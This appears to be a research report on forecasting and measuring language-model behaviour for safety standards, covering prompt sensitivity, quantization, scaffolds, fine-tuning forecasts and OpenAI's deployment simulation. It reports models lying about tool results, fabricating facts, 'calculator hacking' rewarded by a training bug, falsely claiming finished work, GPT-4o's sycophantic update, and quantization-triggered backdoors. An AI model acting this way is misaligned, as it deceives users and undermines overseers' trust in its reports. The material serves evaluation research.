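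Rounding doesn't systematically favour good answers over bad ones, so nobody can predict whether it will make a particular reply better or worse. Over many questions or repeats the changes mostly average out, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends at least ten runs on small tests. The retailer should also keep records of its assistant's replies, because asking a customer's question again may not reproduce the answer they complained about.

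### Wording, format and system prompts

How a user or tester words a request can affect results more than the random seed does. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which accuracy differed by up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning, and another in which rewording the questions changed the ranking of the models. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points. These are extreme cases, and much of the evidence comes from models released before 2025.

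The direction and size of such effects are hard to predict. Which prompts will do worst is often unpredictable, according to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), and the best order of examples for one model often does not suit another. But some tendencies are steadier. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what they would deal with first when, for example, rain was falling on an unframed watercolour and on a dog already wearing a waterproof coat. Rewording 262 of these questions made no statistically reliable difference to how often four models put the dog, or its equivalent, first.

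There is less controlled evidence on system prompts. Fraser and colleagues list them among the things known to affect safety scores but did not vary them. Developers usually write a system prompt to change a model's behaviour in a particular way, and it often works, as when Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls. But an instruction can stop working after fine-tuning. An early version of the Greek model was told to reason in English and did not do so on any of 1,000 questions, and a retrained version did so less than half the time. The retailer can reasonably expect fewer promises of refunds if it tells its assistant never to make them, but it can't predict how many fewer or what else will change. Small edits to system prompts have preceded some failures in released products.

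### Compressing the weights

*Quantization* stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that in published tests, compressed models refuse harmful requests more often or less often depending on the model and the method of compression. The changes it reports for 8-bit versions are all consistent with no effect. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), stronger compression does not always do more harm, although Fraser and colleagues cite work in which 2-bit versions were less safe than 4-bit and 8-bit ones.

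The choice of model can affect refusal rates more than compression does. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five medical models at 16 bits refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests, a wider range than compression produced in any one of them. Two of the five also became substantially less safe when compressed to 4 bits, including one whose refusal rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%.

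Developers may be able to guess which refusals compression puts at risk. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites a comparison in which compression broke the refusals that had been closest to failing in the original model. It also cites attacks that make a model behave well at full precision and badly once compressed. An inspector who tests only the full-precision version could miss the bad behaviour.

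### The software around an agent

An agent depends on software, often called a scaffold or harness, that gives the model its tools, passes back the results and decides when to stop. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts had to allow for large differences between simple and elaborate scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects more examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of one set of tasks with software built for coding and 34% with a general-purpose alternative. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%.

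In contrast, two of the three models tested in the newer *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) scored almost the same with three different scaffolds, while the third lost 5.8 to 7.5 points with one of them. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. However, one model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

The disagreement may come partly from what the researchers compared. In the first set of results, specialised software beat a general-purpose alternative for every model, so a developer could have predicted which would do better. When all the tools suit the job, a developer has less reason to expect a particular one to win. Small tests can also exaggerate the differences. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold altered a model's result by up to 4 tasks out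 of 15, but the noise from trying each task only once was about 2 tasks.

How much the scaffold affects model rankings also depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) scored how well rankings agreed across scaffolds. The scores ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing research, though the lower figure is very uncertain. The paper recommends using several scaffolds to judge a model. Testers judging a finished product can treat the scaffold as part of the product.

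### Rules about a range of settings

A design standard that prescribed one prompt format, precision or scaffold would have weak support, because the best setting for one model may be a poor one for the next. A process standard can instead require the developer to test a range of settings and report the spread. The retailer could vary the wording of refund questions, the precision and the tools, then publish the lowest, average and highest rates of false statements. It would have to fix the range before testing so that it couldn't leave out settings that gave bad results.

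The number of combinations grows quickly. Five wordings, two precisions and two sets of tools make 20 combinations, so testing each with 30,000 replies would take 600,000 replies. The retailer could instead test 30,000 replies in total, picking a combination at random for each. If none contained a false statement, it could be 95% confident that the average rate across the combinations was below 10 in 100,000. But each combination would get only about 1,500 replies, so any one of them could have a rate of nearly 200 in 100,000 and still show no failures.

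If the retailer retrains on the same transcripts, it gets a new model, and a performance standard should require it to repeat the tests. Even reusing the original seed doesn't reproduce a model exactly, so it makes more sense to check whether the measured properties stay within a stated range, which is how one proposal defines reproducibility.

### When a run is too expensive to repeat

The largest training runs cost too much to repeat. Chang and colleagues cite a study of ten 7-billion-parameter models that took about 15,000 processor-hours each, and the K2 Team's largest model has more than fifty times as many parameters. This matters less for performance standards, because a developer can test one finished model thoroughly without training another. It is a much more serious problem for a design standard, which has to rest on evidence that a choice works in general.

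Researchers have proposed ways to estimate the spread without repeating full training runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of a billion parameters, varying either the starting values or the order of the data. Benchmarks whose scores varied most between these runs also tended to fluctuate most between the last few saved copies of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect match). A developer can measure those fluctuations with no extra training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeats only the last 10% of a run, each time with different data. Average scores from three such repeats had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, although scores on single tests differed by more than a point.

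Both methods could understate how much safety varies. In Chang and colleagues' tests, models that shared a pretraining run gave in to nearly the same requests (a correlation of 0.984), while models from separate runs on the same data overlapped less (0.811). Copies and branches of one run would probably miss much of the variation between separate runs. Repeating smaller runs would capture it, but the spread may change with model size, as it did between the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models in *Correctness vs Efficiency*.

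Developers can also choose less noisy measures. On ARC-Challenge, Madaan and colleagues found that the average score was 46 times the standard deviation between seeds when they counted correct answers, and 382 times when they scored the probability a model gave to its answers.

The retailer can repeat its training more easily than the company that built its base model, because fine-tuning on a few thousand transcripts takes less compute. Five runs with the doubtful transcripts and five without could reveal a large effect. But all ten would start from the same base model, so they couldn't show whether other retailers would get the same result with a different one.

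## Tests of forecasts made before training

Developers can learn what a choice does by paying for repeated training runs, but a forecast would be cheaper. Many results look obvious afterwards, so the useful evidence comes from studies in which people or AI models made predictions and researchers scored them against what happened.

There is little evidence of this kind on whether experts foresaw emergent misalignment. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, says the team ran a "little survey" in which people predicted the result without being told what it was. They did not expect it. Evans gives no numbers and knows of no earlier theory that predicted the effect. The survey covered only one result, which became well known because it was surprising, so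 it is weak evidence of how well researchers predict ordinary results. Betley and colleagues conclude that the field needs a science that can predict when an intervention will cause misalignment. A benchmark published in September 2026 measures how well forecasters can currently make such predictions.

### Five thousand questions about fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues wrote more than 5,000 questions, each about whether a particular fine-tuning run would make a particular failure more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as flattery and deception. They don't cover every combination, because the researchers didn't fine-tune every model on every dataset.

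Each dataset has 1,000 examples. Ten datasets each show one flaw in one field, such as business advice that flatters the user, and the researchers kept only examples that an AI safety monitor would not flag. Six contain ordinary questions with correct answers. The other 16 come from two public collections of training conversations, and flawed examples make up between 0% and 50% of each. A dataset with 10% flawed examples is closer to the retailer's transcripts than the almost wholly flawed datasets in most earlier experiments are.

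To decide whether a failure had increased, the researchers compared the model's answers to their multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning, taking 20 answers to each question. They required two things:

- *The rise is consistent.* A statistical test that compares the two models question by question has to give p < 0.05.
- *The rise is larger than normal drift.* The average rise has to exceed a floor, μ + Kσ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change after six harmless fine-tuning runs on the same model. The researchers chose K for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless cases would pass by mistake.

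Suppose harmless training raises a model's flattery rate by 0.2 percentage points on average, σ is 0.3 points and K is 2. The floor is then 0.8 points, so a rise from 3% to 3.5% would not count but a rise to 4% could. For very stable models the floor is close to zero, so 15% of the positive cases from flawed datasets are rises of less than one point, which a customer would not notice. Excluding the smallest rises from the test hardly changed the results.

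Chen and colleagues tested their forecasting method in the situation of a developer who has experience with older models and wants to know about a new one. They fitted the method to results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest. They also held back nine datasets, so every test case combines a new model with new data. The failure increased in 95 of the 426 test cases (22%).

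### Asking a model directly

The simplest method is to describe the case to a leading AI model, show it 100 of the training examples and ask for a probability. The 17 models that Chen and colleagues tried performed poorly, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The target model scored 0.448 when asked to predict its own behaviour.

Forecasts improved when the forecaster could also see how the same data had affected weaker models. AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from seeing results from the first weaker model. The retailer could use this method by fine-tuning a small model on its transcripts before training the one it intends to release.

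### Combining four signals

The researchers' own method does better without any trial run on the new data. One AI model searches the dataset and writes a short report on any bad patterns in it. A second model reads the report and scores the data, and a formula combines four signals:

- α, how often this failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- γ, how consistently the dataset pushes towards this particular failure
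- B, the highest γ that the dataset receives for any of the 16 failures
- b, how often the model already picks the bad answer before fine-tuning

Each signal enters the formula as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. The probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

A case that is average in every respect gets a probability of 12%. If B and γ are both one standard deviation above average, the probability rises to 48%. If the failure is also common, with α one standard deviation above average, it rises to 71%.

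The weight on γ is negative because γ and B are nearly the same number in most cases (a correlation of 0.97), so it is not evidence that pushing towards a failure makes it less likely. Removing γ makes no real difference to the forecasts, which depend mostly on B. B also has a correlation of 0.79 with the number of different failures that a dataset causes, which fits the finding that a narrow flaw can affect behaviour broadly.

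The combined method reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. When the researchers gave the same four signals to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a prompt, it ranked the cases almost as well (AUROC 0.785), but its probabilities were much less accurate (Brier score 0.206).

### How good a score of 0.134 is

A constant forecast of the 22% base rate would score about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22²). The combined method's score of 0.134 is roughly a fifth better. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases well, but its score of 0.206 was worse than the constant forecast's.

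A forecaster can beat the constant forecast without looking at the data, because some failures are more common than others. Chen and colleagues tested how much each kind of information adds:

| Information used | Brier score | AUROC, all cases | AUROC within one failure mode | AUROC within one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common the failure is (α) | 0.153 | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| α and the model's starting rate (b) | 0.148 | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
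| α, b and the reading of the data (B) | 0.133 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |

Reading the data improves the Brier score by only about an eighth compared with the forecasts of someone who knows how common each failure is, but that person can't tell one dataset from another. If the retailer wants to know which of several sets of transcripts is most likely to produce a model that flatters users, the relevant column is the one for a single failure mode. In that column, knowing α alone is no better than guessing, while reading the data gives an AUROC of 0.8.

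The method is much weaker at distinguishing between models. For a given dataset and failure, only b differs between models, and its effect is small. Yet in the training results, the combination of model and dataset accounted for up to 40% of the variance, compared with up to 33% for the dataset. The 40% includes random noise, so the real share is smaller. Chen and colleagues say their method mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. A regulator could not rely on it to decide which base models can safely be trained on a risky dataset.

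### False alarms

A rule has to turn probabilities into decisions. On a version of the test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the combined method was right 69.7% of the time. Assume, for illustration, that it flags 70% of the cases where a failure would increase and clears 70% of the cases where it would not. If 22% of 1,000 cases are positive, the results are:

| | Failure increases | Failure doesn't increase | Total |
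|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 154 | 234 | 388 |
| Cleared | 66 | 546 | 612 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 388 flagged cases, 234 (60%) would be false alarms. A design standard that banned training in every flagged case would block 234 harmless combinations to stop 154 harmful ones, and it would still let 66 harmful ones through.

When failures are rarer, a larger share of the forecaster's warnings are false alarms. The 22% reflects the datasets the researchers chose to build, most of which contain deliberate flaws. If only 2% of ordinary cases were positive, the forecaster would flag 308 out of 1,000, and 294 of those (95%) would be false alarms.

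False alarms also become more common when a rule covers many failures at once. A harmless dataset has a 70% chance of being cleared for any one failure. If the errors were independent, its chance of being cleared for all 16 would be 0.7¹⁶, or about 1 in 300. The errors are not independent, because B is the same for every failure, so more than 1 in 300 harmless datasets would pass. But a rule that required a clean forecast for every failure could still stop a large share of harmless training.

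A process standard could use such forecasts more sensibly by requiring extra tests where they predict a problem. In the example, a developer who examined the 388 flagged cases closely would find 70% of the problems with 39% of the work. The developer would still need to run some tests on the cleared cases, since about 11% of them would go wrong.

The value of a required forecast also depends on the cost of training. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples is cheap, so the retailer might do better to train the assistant and test it. Forecasts would save much more before an expensive run, but Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning (training on sample answers) with 1,000 examples. Their results don't cover pretraining, reinforcement learning or much larger datasets. They also cover only failures that someone has already named and written questions for, which nobody had done for emergent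 misalignment before 2025.

### Using forecasts to clean data

A forecast could also help the developer choose which examples to remove. Chen and colleagues had a model read 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, and removed the 244 it flagged as showing a predicted failure. On multiple-choice tests of four models, fine-tuning on the remaining conversations caused less misalignment than fine-tuning on all of them.

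Filtering mostly produced tiny reductions in misalignment. For GPT-4.1, it lowered the average rise in misaligned answers from 1.28 to 1.17 percentage points. Removing 244 conversations at random instead lowered the rise more, to 0.73 points, although on two other models random removal was worse than no removal. Filtering helped more when the data contained a definite problem. With 10% flattering business advice mixed into the conversations, it cut the added misalignment by 26% on one model and 59% on another.

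The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 in open-ended audits. Another AI model held conversations of up to 30 turns with the fine-tuned model and rated how concerning its behaviour was from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.13 without filtering and by 0.09 with filtering, but the difference between these increases was too small to distinguish from chance. A retailer that filtered its transcripts this way could not assume that its assistant would behave better with customers.

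### Forecasts from a model's internal activity

Other researchers forecast the effects of data by looking at what happens inside the model when it reads them. These are called *white-box* methods, and they require access to the model's parameters. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use a method with four steps:

1. Run the original model on each training example and record its internal activity at the last token.
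2. Average these recordings over the dataset.
3. Ask the original model test questions while adding the average, multiplied by a chosen strength, to its activity in every layer.
4. Count how often it shows the unwanted behaviour, and use that rate as the forecast.

They tried this on datasets that pass on a preference without mentioning it, as in the owl experiment. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could find the preference by reading the data. The results for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters were mixed:

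| Preferred answer | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third predicts the right direction but misses the size of a huge change, and the fourth predicts the wrong direction. The comparison also makes the method look better than it would in practice, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet doesn't know which strength will work best, and the choice matters. In one set of Reagan forecasts, based on only four training examples, increasing the strength from 2 to 3 changed the forecast from 17.6% to zero.

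The method also gave poor guidance on which dataset was safer. For four datasets with no openly harmful content, it correctly forecast that the model would become less safe after training on each. But its highest forecast was for a set of general instructions, while the model's safety actually fell most after training on secure code. The method took about 20% of the processor time of fine-tuning, which saved about 35 minutes on one processor in the panda test. For a dataset of that size, training the model and testing it would have taken little more time and given the right answer.

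Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, had better results with *preference data*, pairs of answers with one marked as better. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. They predicted that training would make a feature more common in the model's own answers if it appeared more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

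They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Dolci, a public dataset, and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in how much groups of features changed. Predictions about a particular kind of request, such as speculative physics questions, explained 58%. Many of these kinds of request make up only about 0.1% of the data, so training may not change the model's response to them much.

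The researchers also used the method to find preferred answers in Dolci that complied with unsafe requests. This was a useful warning, because the trained model did become less safe. In another case, after training had made the model use too much bold type, emoji and other formatting, they repeated the training with a penalty for the unwanted feature, which brought formatting back towards its earlier level. Biderman and colleagues call for this kind of step from predicting to intervening.

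Bhalla and colleagues obtained a high R² of 0.9, but they measured the change on prompts from the same dataset. They showed that a model learns the behavior its training data reward and repeats it on similar requests. Emergent misalignment concerns behavior on requests unlike the training data, which is harder to forecast. The study also covers only one model and one dataset.

The retailer couldn't use either white-box method if it fine-tuned a closed model through a company's online service. The model's owner could run the check on its customers' data, and a process standard might reasonably include this step.

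### Predicting which idea will work

Developers also forecast whether a change will improve performance. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models on such forecasts in October. They took eight past competition tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs and predicting taxi fares, and had AI models propose 288 changes to existing solutions, half intended to improve the score and half to worsen it. They gave each of the five models the task, the current code and its score, and the proposed change, and asked it to predict the new score. They analysed 269 of the changes.

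The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time. Its forecasts explained about half of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.49). Accuracy varied widely between tasks, so a developer with a new task wouldn't know how accurate a forecast would be. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on spotting toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 to 0.02.

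All five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. This isn't a reason to scale the forecasts up, because an unsure forecaster should make predictions that are less extreme than the outcomes. The figures from Bansal and colleagues imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8, so its large forecasts were slightly too high.

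Forecasts of this quality are useful for deciding what to try first. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, under simple assumptions, always choosing the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest from a large set would achieve about 70% of the gain from choosing the best one. But these forecasts would be a poor reason to forbid low-ranked ideas. The tasks also involve small models with clear scores, and the results of training a large language model might be harder to predict.

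### Comparisons with human experts

A standard might instead rely on expert judgement about which methods are good. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested the reliability of such judgement in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave 25 researchers descriptions of pairs of competing methods from published papers on language models and asked which method in each pair had scored better. Five people with a relevant background judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, no better than tossing a coin. The figure rose only to 60.0% when counting just the answers of the person who turned out to be most accurate on each topic.

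The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it look up older papers. This system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), against the experts' 22, but with so few pairs the size of the gap is very uncertain. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, it scored 77%. On 33 unpublished ideas, it got 21 right (63.6%), a score that guessing would equal or beat about 8% of the time.

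Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored only about 50% on the full test, and other leading models did little better. The scoring was strict: a model got no credit if its answer changed when the two ideas swapped places. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also found that training on past results helped. After fine-tuning on more than 10,000 of 11,488 pairs of ideas, an 8-billion-parameter model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. They left out pairs with very close scores, which made the task easier.

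The experts' poor result is evidence against a design standard that rests only on a panel's opinion of which of two credible methods will work better. It doesn't show that the experts know nothing about good practice. They could not run any tests, and Wen's pairs come from published papers, so both methods usually had some merit.

These studies suggest that records of past results improve forecasts more than general ability does. A process standard could help by requiring developers to record what they changed in each training run, what they expected and what happened. Adding more records of the same kind may soon stop helping, though, since the combined method of Chen and colleagues improved little after about 1,000 past cases.

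### Choosing the next experiment

Developers usually run an experiment, look at the result and decide what to try next, so they rarely have to act on a single unchecked forecast. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single processor with a limit of 40 hours. Compared with the best attempt by a human expert on the same task, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

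They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. They divided each error by the typical change between one experiment and the next in the same run. If scores usually moved by two points and a forecast missed by one, the scaled error was 0.5. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average scaled error of 0.608, and predicting that it would equal the best score so far gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.211, because repeating an experiment with a new random seed changes the result. The best models' average error is about halfway between 0.608 and 0.211.

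Leading models can therefore choose experiments better than experts do and still miss much of what is predictable about the results. Good development seems to depend at least as much on running informative tests as on predicting results, which favours process standards over design standards.

Jaffe and Sherburn also describe habits that such a standard could require. In the transcripts they reviewed, the most successful human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it was worse at judging whether an improvement was real.

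Experiments also help less when the developer doesn't know what to measure. On four of the tasks, the researchers withheld the scoring method, and the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The model usually built its own test, based on a guess about which public data would be similar. The retailer would have to do much the same, because no public benchmark measures how often its assistant misstates the store's refund policy.

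## Forecasts and failures in released systems

A developer that already has users can test a new model on real requests from records of their past conversations. Williams and colleagues used this method, OpenAI's deployment simulation, to forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave, and then compared the forecasts with what the models did in use.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

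1. *Sample conversations.* Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. *Generate new replies.* Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. *Look for new failures.* Run an automated audit of the replies to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
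4. *Estimate the rates.* Write a fixed grading instruction for each failure, have another model apply it to every reply, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
5. *Check the forecast.* After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a common problem in conventional tests. But GPT-5.2 judged simulated conversations to be tests 5.1% of the time, about as rarely as it did real ones (5.4%).

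The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate speech, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were in use. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are better evidence, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. However, they registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced it on 20 April, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic. They looked at the outcomes the next day.

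The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave and that the company already uses in launch decisions. The other assumed that each failure would be as common as in the previous model.

### What the forecasts got right

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, in which a type of harmful content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change.

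A developer can't know beforehand which failures will change a lot, so 12 out of 13 overstates how reliable a prediction is when it is made. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation got the direction right 20 times and the prompts 16 times. According to the published rates, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 comparisons. The direction was right in 10 of those, and the real change was that large in 7.

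Across 60 combinations of failure and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, which compares rates by their ratio. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. Even a crude forecast will correlate well with the outcomes, because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

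### What they got wrong

The team had registered a test of whether the simulation would beat the assumption that rates stay the same. It did not. The test used this penalty for each behaviour:

penalty = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here N is the number of real replies examined, K is the number of bad ones and p is the forecast rate. The penalty is larger when the forecast made the actual count less likely. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time (a p-value of 0.66).

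A few common behaviours dominate the average. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. The two results almost cancel out in the average.

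The simulation also beat the difficult prompts in six of the nine categories where the team could compare rates, but the evidence for that advantage is weak. The forecasts registered before release did not beat the prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts did, but the team then found errors in its analysis, and correcting them reduced the advantage (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

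The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and in a later model it was 21 times more common than predicted. A forum user, Jayjader, quoted a passage from OpenAI's blog saying that a training bug had accidentally rewarded superficial use of web tools, and that calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour. When the researchers later used the same method to audit simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, they concluded that it would have revealed the problem before release.

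### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because users start asking for different things. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Any difference between this simulation and GPT-5.4's real behaviour must come from the simulated environment, while the original forecast can differ from this simulation only because it used a different sample of conversations.

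Suppose the actual rate is 30 per 100,000, the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations was 8. The environment accounts for a factor of 3 and the sample for a factor of 1.25, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 3.75. The two errors can also go in opposite directions and partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's. They have since corrected this, which is encouraging, but they have yet to show that the correction improves forecasts for a new release. They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some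 of this variation, but it still suggests that developers should use recent conversations for their forecasts.

Errors of this size could let a model meet a performance standard on its forecast and then fail it in use. GPT-5.4 would have done so under a rule that limited calculator hacking to 20 in 100,000 replies. A regulator could allow for the typical error by requiring a forecast below 13, but allowing for a 21-fold error would mean requiring a forecast below 1, which would block many acceptable models. It would be better to use the forecast when deciding whether to release a model and then measure the actual rate in use. A process standard could require developers to publish both figures, so that outsiders can judge how far to trust the next forecast.

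### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of other tool calls, and read-only access to network services.

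They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used its coding agent, Codex. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The simulated failure rates for GPT-5.4 were also close to the real ones. That model was already in use, so the comparison tests the environment but not the ability to forecast. The researchers did forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories, but they report no outcomes to check this against.

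### Repeating the study with public conversations

Outside testers can't see users' private conversations with a company's models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They had five newer models each write a final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use. Both researchers had worked on the original study, so this was not an independent replication.

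The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. In the three releases that Williams and colleagues compared, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts made with WildChat were also right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside tester could use WildChat to identify the more common failures, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model meets a numerical limit.

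Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours they associate with agents as for the other behaviours. The six include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. They must have calculated this ratio differently from their other averages, because they report an average error of only 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six. Larger errors are to be expected for these behaviours, since two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages and few resemble agent work. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use.

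Outside testers also can't usually read the model's private reasoning, which can reveal whether it meant to deceive. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error rose from 3.6 to 4.0 for misalignment and roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

### One company's graders and users

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which built the models, wrote the grading instructions and chose the conversations. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies, it halves both the forecast and the measured rate, so the forecast looks as accurate as it would if the grader caught every lie. Agreement between the two rates shows that the grader was consistent, but it could still have miscounted the lies.

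The main study left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It also left out companies that build products on OpenAI's models, so the results don't cover a customer-service assistant like the retailer's.

The retailer could run its own simulation by having the assistant answer customers' messages from its transcripts. But a few thousand transcripts might not yield the roughly 30,000 test replies needed to check a limit of 10 false statements in 100,000. Even OpenAI's samples are too small for the rarest failures, so Williams and colleagues recommend keeping targeted tests for those.

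### A flattering update to GPT-4o

Companies' own reports of failures can explain why testing missed them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new reward probably increased the flattery further. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed only too much attention to short-term feedback.

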